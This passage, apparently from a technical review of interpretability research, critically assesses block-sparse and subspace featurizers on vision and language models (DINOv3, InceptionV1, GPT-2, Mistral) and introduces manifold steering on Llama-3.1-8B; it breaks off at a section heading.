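A 16-dimensional block can leave most of its dimensions unused. Fel and colleagues measured how many it uses by calculating the stable rank, which is the total variance of the block's codes divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 16 if it is spread equally across all sixteen. The average rose with block size at first but levelled off near 3, even for blocks of 16. In their post on the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most visual concepts are two- to four-dimensional, and suggest that this may be because pictures are projections of a three-dimensional world.

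That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. The paper's appendix also gives the effective rank, which accounts for the share of variance in every direction (it is the exponential of the shares' entropy). For 16-dimensional blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants, the effective rank was 60 to 66 percent of the maximum, or about ten dimensions. This is compatible with a low stable rank. For example, if one direction carries a third of the variance and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. Only the Group Lasso blocks were small by both measures, with an effective rank of about 2.7.

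The sweep also left out dictionaries with more than 160,000 directions, so blocks of size 16 occur only in dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 blocks. Dictionaries with 32,768 blocks had at most four dimensions per block, so their stable rank could not exceed 4. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe their estimate as an average over 32,000 concepts. If those concepts come from the largest dictionaries, the limit on dictionary size fixed the upper end of their range in advance.

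### One block for a family of curve detectors

Earlier work on curve detection in InceptionV1 gives researchers known features to test a BSF against. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of neurons in the model's early layers, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation. Gorton later used an SAE to find atoms for the orientations that the neurons missed. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and found a single block that is active for curves at every orientation.

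They then drew curves at 1,800 orientations around the full circle and recorded the block's contribution to each activation. As the curve turns, the contribution traces a closed loop, which they split into Fourier modes like those of the months. The first mode distinguishes all orientations, the second repeats every 180 degrees, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. Together they account for 89 percent of the variance. According to Fel and colleagues, the second mode explains why some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations.

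Enough Fourier modes can describe any signal, including noise, so the researchers compared the block with a null baseline in the paper's appendix. To build it, they kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block.

| Percentage of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
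| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Baseline: mode 1 only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline: mode 1 plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second and third modes are hundreds of times stronger than in the noise baseline, which rules out noise and the featurizer itself as their source, but ordinary curve detectors could still produce them. A set of detectors puts all its energy in the first mode only if each detector's response follows a cosine. If the detectors are evenly spaced and each fires evenly over a quarter of the circle, the first three modes carry 54, 27 and 6 percent of the variance. The higher modes may therefore come from narrow tuning, so their presence doesn't show that the network treats them as separate symmetries. The stronger result is that what looked like many separate detectors fits in one block as a connected loop.

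The curve block also shows that the stable rank is a poor guide to a concept's shape. Orientation is a single number, so the loop has an intrinsic dimension of one. Each Fourier mode needs two dimensions, so four modes give the loop a span dimension of at least eight. Yet if the two dimensions of each mode vary equally and the modes don't overlap, the stable rank is about 3.4. A block of size 4 could hold only the first two modes, which carry 77 percent of the variance, and the rest would go into other blocks or be lost. The word-count theory predicts the same kind of rippled curve for months, but this network has never seen text.

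### Detecting classes and covering regions

To test whether blocks correspond to recognisable concepts in DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for the single block that best detected each ImageNet class. They scored detection with F1, which penalises both missed images and false alarms. Blocks scored higher than SAE atoms regardless of how many were active, and the gap widened with block size.

The comparison favored the blocks, though. For each class and block, the researchers fitted the direction inside the block that best separated the class from the others, while each SAE atom had only its own direction. A larger block has more directions to choose from, so some of its lead comes from size alone. Letting the SAE combine as many atoms as the block has dimensions would have been fairer. And because the test picks one direction per class, a block that mixes several unrelated concepts could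 still score well on each of them.

They also measured how smoothly a concept's strength varies across an image. For each concept, they took the 14-by-14 map of its strength in each patch, scaled the map so that its squared values add up to 1, and summed the absolute differences between neighbouring patches. On this scale, 25 scattered patches of equal strength score 20, and the same 25 patches in a solid square score 4. With 64 active units, the maps for blocks of size 4 were about five times smoother than those for single atoms.

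If a block covers a whole object that an SAE divides among several atoms, its map should be smooth. But a block that merged an object with its background would also have a smooth map, because the edge between them would disappear. Measuring the norms of random groups of SAE atoms would show how much smoothness comes from pooling alone.

### Lighting and shadow

Coherent regions might also reflect physical properties of the scene, such as where the light falls. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, in the graphics program Blender, varying the sun's direction and height. They ranked the blocks by how closely each one's contribution followed the lighting across all twelve.

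One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, another tracked the amount of cast shadow, and both fired on every model. The sunlight block's norm followed the true brightness at each height of the sun, and the colours in its map ordered the lit regions by how strongly they were lit.

This is the paper's best evidence that a block can represent something other than an object or its parts, because the renderer supplies the true values. But Fel and colleagues chose the two blocks from thousands by the same measure they then use as evidence, and new models or photographs with known lighting would make a fairer test. Brightness is also a single quantity, so a straight direction might track it as well as a block does. They say an SAE would split lighting into many atoms, but they report no SAE results on the same renders. An earlier paper, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues,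 2025), suggests that SAEs can find lighting in some form. It describes SAE atoms for lighting style and motion blur in DINOv2, the previous model in the series. These atoms fire only on the registers, extra tokens that hold information about the image as a whole.

In the same study, one of the atoms most useful for classifying an image as a rabbit fires everywhere except on the rabbit, and stops firing when the researchers remove the rabbit from the image. They call such atoms "Elsewhere" concepts. A patch's activation contains information from the rest of the image, so even if a map shows a block firing on grass, the block may not represent grass.

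### Independent tests on DINOv3 and CLIP

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained their own block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. After trying many configurations, they settled on three-dimensional blocks with 64 active at a time. They then rendered simple images that varied in colour, position, orientation, spatial frequency and shape, and found blocks dedicated to each property, which agrees with the Blender result.

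Their interventions on ImageNet pictures give less support to the idea of one concept per block. Removing or adding blocks did affect the corresponding features, but most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. They describe these experiments briefly and give no figures, so we don't know how many blocks a typical feature spans. The splitting is at least consistent with their synthetic tests, in which allowing too many active blocks made splitting worse. With 64 active blocks per patch, a concept may have plenty of room to occupy several.

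They also paired blocks in one model with blocks in the other that tend to fire on the same images. A few hundred pairs matched strongly, and blocks with no counterpart in the other model were rare.

To compare DINOv3 and CLIP more directly, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a block crosscoder, which gives both models' activations a shared code. Of its 8,192 blocks, 4,096 could contribute to both models, 2,048 only to DINOv3 and 2,048 only to CLIP. It explained 71 percent of the variance in DINOv3's activations and 66 percent in CLIP's, both below the 80 percent that Fel and colleagues consider necessary for classification. Jerpelea and Ananthram then checked how many blocks from each model's own BSF had a match in the crosscoder.

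| | DINOv3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a match | 82% | 53% |
| Of these, in the shared group | 26% | 62% |
| In the DINOv3-only group | 73% | 5% |
| In the CLIP-only group | 1% | 33% |

The crosscoder reproduced most of DINOv3's blocks but only about half of CLIP's. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual features are a subset of DINOv3's or just harder to recover.

The table is also hard to reconcile with the pairing experiment. If blocks without a counterpart are rare, it is odd that almost three quarters of the matched DINOv3 blocks are in the group that CLIP can't use. That group also contains 5 percent of the CLIP matches, and a DINOv3-only block that fires together with a CLIP block probably represents something both models contain. The groups may therefore reflect how training filled the available blocks as well as real differences between the models. Matching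 also measures only agreement between two featurizers, which could both split a concept in the same way.

### Are most visual concepts two- to four-dimensional?

A stable rank of 3 would be informative if each block contained one concept, but unrelated concepts sharing a block can produce the same value. Suppose three straight features, say for stripes, wheels and snow, occupy perpendicular directions in one block, fire equally often and never fire together. The variance is then the same in all three directions, so the stable rank and effective rank are both 3, as they would be for points spread evenly over a sphere. Four unrelated clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron centred on the origin would also give 3.

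This kind of merging occurred in Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic tests. A network with a large share of one-dimensional concepts could therefore produce an average stable rank well above 1. Splitting lowers the average, because half of a concept uses fewer dimensions than the whole. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in DINOv3.

Fel and colleagues offer some evidence against merging. Their galleries show blocks whose contents vary smoothly within one recognisable concept, such as the parts of a hand from the wrist to the fingertips. For a block that fires on cabbages and cauliflowers, they synthesised images to match points along a path through the block, and the images changed gradually from leaves to florets. Fel, Kowal and Byun add that the points in a block rarely form a line and usually form dense, connected clouds. Three merged features that fire separately would form three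 lines crossing at the origin, so a cloud counts against that kind of merging, although merged features that often fire together could still fill a cloud.

These examples make it very likely that some blocks hold a single multidimensional concept, but they can't show that most do, because the researchers selected them from thousands. The paper's quantitative measures don't distinguish blocks that hold one concept from blocks that merge several, either. Any block that saves bits scores well on description length, even if its contents don't belong together, and a merged block can do well on class detection and smoothness for the reasons given above.

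Chang and Krutsylo tested the coherence of every block in small featurizers for DINOv3. For each block, they sorted the six images with the strongest responses into three pairs. Three separate runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, which didn't know which method had produced the images, judged whether the marked regions in each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object, part or material. In a Vanilla BSF trained with additional losses based on object labels, 67.9 percent of pairs shared a specific meaning. With their own method, which also uses the labels to choose each block's starting directions, 93.4 percent did.

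About a third of the pairs in the Vanilla BSF therefore had no specific meaning in common, despite the labels. We can't apply that figure to the featurizers of Fel and colleagues, because Chang and Krutsylo used only 75 blocks, so few that unrelated concepts have to share a block. A reviewer may also see nothing in common between the two ends of a genuine manifold because they look so different. Like the synthetic tests, the improvement to 93.4 percent suggests that the problem lies in training rather than in the architecture.

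Applying the irreducibility scores of Engels and colleagues to every block, preferably in the block's full space, would help find blocks whose points lie along separate lines. It would also be useful to train the same featurizer on artificial activations that contain only one-dimensional features, with realistic frequencies and correlations. If the stable rank still levelled off near 3, we could infer nothing about the dimension of visual concepts from the DINOv3 result.

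### Landmarks instead of curves

Fel, Wang and colleagues propose a different description of the same kind of activations, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. Its basic units are archetypes, fixed points in activation space that serve as landmarks, such as a typical rabbit among the animals or a typical brown among the colours. A token takes a convex mixture of the archetypes in each relevant set, meaning a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. Its activation is the sum of these mixtures:

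x = z₁A₁ + z₂A₂ + …

The rows of Aᵢ are the archetypes in the i-th set, and zᵢ is the list of weights. Only a few sets are active for any token.

The formula looks the same as the one for block-sparse featurizers, and both describe an activation as a sum of points from a few regions, but the weights differ. A block's coordinates can take any values, so its subspace is unbounded. The weights in a convex mixture are nonnegative and sum to one, so the mixtures fill a bounded region, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, with the archetypes at its corners. A concept is then a place in this region, and a token has more of the concept the closer it lies to that place.

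The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from attention. An attention head gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output is a convex mixture. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, producing a sum of convex mixtures. But the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes, and the vectors that a head averages change from one image to the next. An activation also includes the token's activation from earlier layers and the output of layers that don't compute averages. The argument therefore makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't show that it is true of the final activations.

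The experimental evidence, from DINOv2, is also suggestive at most, and the researchers call it preliminary. They reconstructed the tokens of an image as convex mixtures of about ten archetypes and got a lower error than an SAE with 32,000 atoms, eight of them active per token. However, they fitted the archetypes to each image separately, while the SAE used the same atoms for every image. A better comparison would be PCA with ten components, also fitted to each image.

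They also found that a straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. This is hard to count as evidence for convex regions, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. The result fits the hypothesis only if the two tokens use different sets of archetypes, and it would also be expected if tokens lay on curved manifolds.

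If the hypothesis is right, it limits what any featurizer can recover from a single layer. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that one can usually split a sum of convex regions into parts in more than one way. For example, a square is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, but also of two squares with sides half as long. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the parts the network actually combined. The proof assumes that every region contributes to every activation. If only a few contribute to each, as block-sparse featurizers assume, a region may appear in enough different combinations for a featurizer to separate it from the others.

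The results from block-sparse featurizers don't distinguish between the two accounts, because a flat subspace can contain either a curved loop or a solid triangle. One place to look for a difference is the centre of the loop. In InceptionV1's curve block, an equal mixture of two opposite orientations would lie near the centre, far from the activation for any single curve. The argument from attention is a reason to expect such mixtures in DINOv3 but not in InceptionV1, which has no attention heads. Researchers could check whether DINOv3 blocks with a ring of values have an empty centre or one filled with intermediate tokens.

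## Multidimensional featurizers on language models

Block-sparse featurizers were built for and tested on images, and Fel and colleagues doubt that they would suit text without changes. The best evidence on whether they would comes from SASA, a subspace featurizer that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on two language models. SASA differs from a Vanilla BSF mainly in that it adds a penalty on unneeded dimensions.

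### Why text might need a different structure

Fel and colleagues cite two papers about time in language. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods for interpreting language models lack the right built-in assumptions about time, and *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE that uses the order of the text.

A BSF treats every activation as a separate example, so shuffling the activations before training would leave its loss unchanged. But topics persist from one token to the next. Suppose a topic's block is on for 1 percent of tokens, in runs of about 200. The BSF's prior treats every token as an independent draw, so encoding that the block is on takes 6.6 bits per token, or about 1,330 bits for the whole run. With a prior that gives the topic a 99.5 percent chance of continuing at each token, the same run takes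 only about 23 bits, including its start and end.

This can't be the whole problem, because it affects images too. Neighbouring patches usually show the same object, and the prior doesn't account for that either, yet the blocks in DINOv3 still covered coherent regions. So a featurizer can learn useful subspaces even when its assumptions about when blocks fire are wrong.

Growing context may be harder for block-sparse featurizers to handle. A word late in a document can carry information about much of the preceding text, so its activation may need more blocks than the first word's, but top-k selection gives both the same number. Earlier words may also change how the network represents a later concept, which the additive model doesn't allow.

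Many concepts in text are also nested. Every terrier is a dog and every dog is an animal, but the prior assumes that blocks activate independently. Top-k selection then favors a "terrier" block that also includes what the "animal" block normally contributes, because the "animal" block can stay off and leave room for another block. Anyone who used the "animal" block to find animals would miss the terriers. SAEs have the same problem, known as absorption, and using blocks does not prevent it.

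Blocks may also be less useful in language models than in vision models. Jerpelea and Ananthram describe features on low-dimensional manifolds as especially frequent in vision, though they don't count such features in either kind of model.

### How Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA

Like a Vanilla BSF, SASA keeps the blocks whose codes have the largest norms. If Eᵢ and Dᵢ are the encoder and decoder matrices of block i, the training loss is

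‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖D₁E₁‖\* + ‖D₂E₂‖\* + …)

where ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the penalty on unneeded dimensions. SASA also uses an auxiliary loss for dead blocks, as the BSFs do.

Dalili and Mahdavi used activations from the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Their main runs had these settings:

| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
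| Dimensions of the activation | 768 | 4,096 |
| Text | OpenWebText | The Pile |
| Training tokens | 150 million | 500 million |
| Blocks | 2,048 of size 6 | 4,096 of size 8 |
| Active blocks | 10 | 10 |

These blocks are larger than the two to four dimensions that worked best on DINOv3, but the penalty should leave unneeded dimensions almost unused.

### What reconstruction costs

The first comparison was with SAEs that other researchers had trained on twice as many tokens. The two prediction scores measure how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the activation. The KL score compares the predicted probabilities, and the CE score compares the prediction loss.

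| | GPT-2, SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, SAE | Mistral, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active coefficients | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| KL score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| CE score | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

Dalili and Mahdavi's conclusion that SASA matches or exceeds standard SAEs is accurate for Mistral, but on GPT-2 SASA was slightly worse on all three measures, with about a third more unexplained variance.

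The Mistral result is hard to interpret because the two featurizers differ in more than their blocks. The SAE came from Engels and colleagues, and part of SASA's lead could come from top-k selection, which SAEs can also use. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained several kinds of SAE themselves on the same data, and a TopK SAE explained 99.3 percent of the variance, compared with 98.9 percent for SASA. They report no equivalent comparison for Mistral.

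Blocks can still be a good choice despite a small loss in accuracy, because they restrict which directions can be active together. The benefit of that restriction can be measured in bits, as Fel and colleagues did for DINOv3. Choosing 10 blocks out of 2,048 takes about 88 bits, while choosing 60 atoms out of the same 12,288 directions takes about 543, so blocks save about 455 bits. Encoding SASA's extra error on GPT-2 takes at most about 160 bits if that error is spread proportionally over all 768 dimensions. By this rough estimate, blocks describe GPT-2's activations more compactly than atoms do, even with equal numbers of directions and active coefficients.

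### Does SASA need less data?

Most of the time spent training a featurizer on a large language model goes to running the model. For a million tokens on Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi measured about 197 seconds for collecting the activations and 8 seconds for the SAE's forward and backward passes. A featurizer that needs half the tokens would therefore take about half as long to train.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect such a saving. For a feature that fills a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, SASA can find the subspace to within an error of ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

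n ≥ 128 d² log(2D/δ) (t/ε)²

activations, where D is the dimension of the activation space. An SAE that uses one atom at a time needs a number of atoms N that grows exponentially with d. Training all of them takes at least about N log N activations, because each atom has to fire at least once.

The exponential eventually exceeds the square, but not for features with few dimensions. Suppose the allowed error is a tenth of the radius, D is 4,096 and δ is 0.05. If we ignore the constant in the formula for N, SASA is guaranteed to succeed on a three-dimensional feature after 1.4 million activations, while the SAE's minimum is about 760. The SAE's minimum becomes larger only at seven dimensions. SASA's guarantee is probably very loose, so this doesn't mean that SASA needs more data in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it has an advantage for features of two to four dimensions.

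The experiments also don't show whether SASA needs less training data than SAEs do. SASA used half as many tokens as the published SAEs, but nobody reports how those SAEs would have done with half the tokens. Training both featurizers on several amounts of data would test this.

### Absorption and automatic labels

Dalili and Mahdavi tested absorption with the first letters of words, which form a simple hierarchy of a letter and the words that begin with it. They prompted the language model for a word's first letter and recorded the activation at the word. For each letter, they chose the coefficients that best predicted it. They then examined the words where a probe on the original activation detected the letter but these coefficients did not.

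Mean absorption is the average share of the letter's signal that up to three other coefficients carry in those cases. Full absorption, a stricter measure, requires that none of the chosen coefficients fire and that a single other coefficient carry at least 40 percent of the signal.

| | GPT-2, SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, SAE | Mistral, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |
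| Full absorption | 49.6% | 4.7% | 23.3% | 11.9% |

The improvement on GPT-2 is large, but much of it comes from the choice of SAE for comparison. Among featurizers trained on the same data, SASA's lead over the best SAE was much smaller. The table also gives AutoInterp scores, which measure how well automatically written labels describe the features.

| GPT-2, layer 7 | Mean absorption | AutoInterp |
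|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.553 | 0.698 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.267 | 0.710 |
| Gated SAE | 0.240 | 0.669 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| TopK SAE | 0.114 | 0.831 |
| SASA | 0.046 | 0.833 |

A TopK SAE has less than half the absorption of a ReLU SAE, and using blocks cuts the remaining absorption by more than half. The labels for SASA score no better than those for the two best SAEs, although one might expect labels for whole blocks to be clearer if single atoms hide the shape of a concept.

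Two details make the absorption scores less certain. They are averages over the missed words, so they don't show how many words each featurizer missed. The paper also defines absorption in terms of single coefficients and directions, without a rule for blocks. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so a block could spread a letter's signal evenly over six coefficients. Each would carry a sixth of the signal, well below the 40 percent needed for full absorption, even if the block as a whole had absorbed the letter. Scoring the blocks by their total contribution would remove this ambiguity.

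If the result holds in such a test, it will weaken part of Fel and colleagues' doubt. Nested concepts would still violate the prior, but a block-sparse featurizer could handle at least this simple kind of nesting better than an SAE.

### One block for time

Engels and colleagues needed 35 SAE atoms in three groups to reconstruct days, months and years in GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi report that a single SASA block of six directions, group 1473, represents days, months, years and seasons.

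The time block was found by ranking all the blocks on how strongly each responded to words about time, using template sentences such as "The meeting is on Friday". A randomly chosen time word produced a larger norm in this block than a randomly chosen non-time word about 94 percent of the time. PCA on the block's codes separated days, months, seasons and years into different regions.

The block responds to time, but it probably doesn't contain everything GPT-2 represents about it. Dalili and Mahdavi also applied PCA to the original activations for prompts about time and needed 14 components to explain 90 percent of the variance. Some of those components may reflect the wording of the prompts, and the word-count theory predicts extra ripples in the curves for months and years. Either way, if six directions replace all 35 atoms, some information must be lost or represented in other blocks.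 The five OpenWebText passages that activate the block most strongly all contain a weekday, so the block may also represent days more strongly than other times.

It is also unclear whether the block represents one concept or several. A token is rarely both a day and a month, so the block may have merged separate features, as sometimes happened in the synthetic tests. Three separate circles for days, months and years would fit exactly into six dimensions. The case for a general representation of time would be stronger if days and months varied along the same directions.

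### A circle that was fitted to the calendar

Dalili and Mahdavi say the block also recovers the cyclic order of the seasons. They averaged the codes for each month and fitted a linear map from the six coordinates to two, with twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order, as the targets. They then averaged the mapped months within each season, and the four seasons appeared in the right order.

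This is weak evidence, because the map was fitted with the calendar as its target. With six coordinates and only twelve months, it can explain about half the variation in the targets even if the months have random positions. Averaging three months at a time then removes much of the remaining error. Four seasons can also be arranged around a circle in only three ways, ignoring direction, so a random arrangement would be correct one time in three even without any fitting. By a rough estimate, this procedure would put the seasons in order most of the time even if the months had random positions.

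Engels and colleagues had a stronger test, because PCA found their circles of days and months without being given the order. The same PCA plot for group 1473 would show whether the block contains those circles. One could also fit the map to eleven months and check where it places the twelfth. The published test of cyclic order doesn't include the weekdays, so it doesn't show whether SASA recovers the weekday circle, the best-known manifold in GPT-2.

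### Places and sports

In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found a block that responds to cities, countries and continents. It ranked place names above other words in 98 percent of pairs, separating them more reliably than group 1473 separated time words. They applied PCA to the block's codes for 3,552 cities and their countries and continents. The three types formed distinct clusters in the plot, which shows at most 2,000 of the cities.

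The prompt could have produced those clusters, because every input had the form "City: … Country: … Continent: …", so each type of place always followed the same label in the same position. Natural sentences would be a fairer test. A map would be more interesting than three clusters, since earlier work had shown that linear probes can recover latitude and longitude from language models, but Dalili and Mahdavi don't test whether the block arranges places by location.

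A third example is a sports block in GPT-2. Words about fighting, words about titles and championships, and general sports terms occupy different parts of it. The block is coherent enough for an automatic label to get a perfect score, but the three groups of words don't form a curve.

These examples show that blocks in a language model can group related words that SAEs might separate, but don't yet show that SASA has found a new manifold. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they can identify a subspace without knowing how the values inside it are organised, and that they often rely on inspecting it by hand. They leave steering within a block to future work, so there is no evidence on whether SASA steers a model better than an SAE does.

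### Regions, small autoencoders and quadratic functions

Other researchers have moved away from single-direction features in different ways. MFA (Shafran et al., 2026) assumes that each activation comes from a single region. This assumption failed badly on synthetic sums of manifolds, but it might suit text better. If the current word accounts for much of an activation, activations for the same word will form a cluster, and a region could describe that cluster well. The region would still be a poor description of topic, tone and anything else that varies independently of the word.

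Dalili and Mahdavi divided 120,000 GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and used PCA to find 16 directions for each. They then reconstructed new activations by combining up to 16 of these local subspaces, which explained 84 percent of the variance, compared with 74 percent for ordinary PCA with 256 components.

They take this to confirm that a mixture of small subspaces describes the activations better than one large subspace. Both methods use up to 256 dimensions per activation, but the mixture can choose them from 4,096 directions for each one, so it has an advantage whatever the true structure. An SAE has the same kind of freedom. The experiment would be more informative about regions if it also included the score for a single cluster, because the gap between using one subspace and using 16 would show how far activations are sums across subspaces.

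In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues also consider data spread over a union of manifolds, in which each point lies on one manifold. They prove that their model's best solutions recover certain data of this kind. They report that the model generally outperforms SAEs of equal capacity on images and language-model activations, with sparser codes and no loss in reconstruction. This result doesn't establish that real activations form a union, however, since a flexible model can also fit sums of points from several manifolds.

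Francel (2026) designed SMixAE to find manifolds in language models without labels. It is closer to SASA because several of its small autoencoders can contribute to the same activation. According to Fel and colleagues, Francel reports that the method fails on synthetic sums of manifolds. This weakness matters for text if a word's activation combines its meaning, grammar and topic.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025) proposed bilinear autoencoders, which replace the directions with quadratic functions. A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums of the activation, such as (u·x)(v·x), and sums of these products can form any quadratic function. On the weekday circle, the squared horizontal and vertical coordinates add up to 1 for every day. One quadratic function can therefore detect that a day is present, whichever day it is, much as a block's norm does.

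Finding the position on the circle is harder. A purely quadratic function has the same value at x and −x, so it can't distinguish opposite points, such as January and July on a circle of months centred on the origin. The seven weekdays have no opposite pairs, but on their circle quadratic functions depend only on twice the angle, which places Friday between Monday and Tuesday. Adding a constant coordinate solves the problem, because multiplying it by the horizontal coordinate gives a linear function.

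### Block-sparse featurizers since August 2026

No published study seems to have trained any of Fel and colleagues' three variants on a text-only language model. The follow-up by Jerpelea and Ananthram used synthetic data and vision models. Chang and Krutsylo also worked on vision, and their method depends on labelled objects in images. Applying it to text would require another source of labels, such as grammatical roles or named people and places.

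The closest related work is *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, which studies models that take in images and written instructions and produce a robot's movements. It reports that block-sparse featurizers found features for perception, language, the robot's posture, the state of the task and progress through an episode, and captured the geometry better than featurizers made of single directions.

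A featurizer that ignores order can still find at least one quantity that unfolds over time, progress through an episode, if the network represents it in each activation. But robot episodes are far simpler than documents, and instructions to a robot contain only a small part of what a language model has to represent.

A direct test on text could use existing data. Bhalla and colleagues have already measured how SAEs divide known manifolds at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, so one could train a Vanilla BSF on the same activations and count how many blocks each manifold occupies. If accumulating context is the problem, as Fel and colleagues suspect, reconstruction should also get worse towards the end of long documents, and letting the number of active blocks vary should reduce this decline.

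## Steering experiments: moving an activation along a manifold

A shape in a plot of activations may have no effect on what the network does. Steering tests this by changing an activation while the network runs and recording the output. If the weekday circle affects the answer, moving an activation around it should change the answer from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Several teams, most of them at Goodfire, have seen such ordered changes. To conclude that the network uses the shape, we would also have to rule out other explanations for these changes.

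### How manifold steering works

The method needs a concept with known values, such as the days of the week. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, and average those that share a value.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the averages, or a surface if the concept has two coordinates. The result is a function s(u) that turns a position u on the curve into an activation.
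3. Choose a start and an end, and divide the stretch of curve between them into small steps.
4. At each step, replace the network's activation with s(u), let the remaining layers run, and record the output.

The usual alternative is a fixed steering vector. To make one, researchers average the activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, such as true and false statements, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this difference v to an activation x, giving x + αv. This works only if adding the same vector has the same effect everywhere, which isn't true on a circle. On the weekday circle, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday should give Friday, but it gives a point far outside the circle and 18 degrees back towards Wednesday.

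The usual baseline in these experiments is a straight line between two average activations. Steering can trace the same line by taking the difference between the two averages as the steering vector and adding it to the first average with a coefficient that grows from 0 to 1.

### A car on a hill

Goodfire introduced the idea with mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The company trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and a random push to the left or right. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's encoder compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and that the averages of these numbers for different car positions lie on a curve. The curve bends round until its ends nearly meet,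 so frames with the car at the left wall and at the goal have similar activations.

Moving an activation along the curve made the car in the predicted frames move smoothly up the hill. Moving it along a straight line between the same two positions made the car blur or left its position unclear, and then the car jumped to the end. Goodfire adds that some straight lines cross the curve at an unrelated position, and the car suddenly appears there.

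A linear probe could read the car's position from the encoder with an R² of about 0.95, so a concept can be easy to read along a single direction but still hard to steer that way. The probe needs only a direction in which position increases on average. To move the car, an intervention also has to set the activation's other coordinates to the values they normally have at the new position.

Wurgaft and colleagues report that distances along the activation curve have a correlation of 0.996 with distances in "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But they calculate this behaviour from the encoder's activations, by turning the distance from each position's average into a probability, and don't use the predicted frames. The test therefore compares the activations with a function of the same activations. The predicted frames are stronger evidence than these correlations, but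 the paper shows them for only one pair of positions.

### Days, months, letters and ages

The main experiments test the language model Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of addition question, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Wurgaft and colleagues recorded activations at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, and averaged them by correct answer. The average for Wednesday therefore includes "two days after Monday" and "one day after Tuesday". They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every average.

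They then fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. They averaged these lists by correct answer as well, and measured the difference between two lists p and q with the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Taking the square root of each probability places every distribution on a sphere of radius 1, where the team could fit a curve. The outputs for weekdays form a ring because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

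The first test compared distances between the same pairs of values in both spaces. In the second, the team steered between pairs of values in 50 steps, measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, and added up the 50 distances. They measured distance as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 for identical distributions.

| Task | Correlation with output distances: along the curve | Correlation with output distances: straight line | Total output deviation: manifold steering | Total output deviation: straight line |
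|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Manifold steering kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to the behaviour manifold, on average, than straight-line steering did. In the published examples, manifold steering moved probability steadily from one value to the next, while straight-line steering made it jump between non-neighbouring values. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value.

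### How much the numbers show

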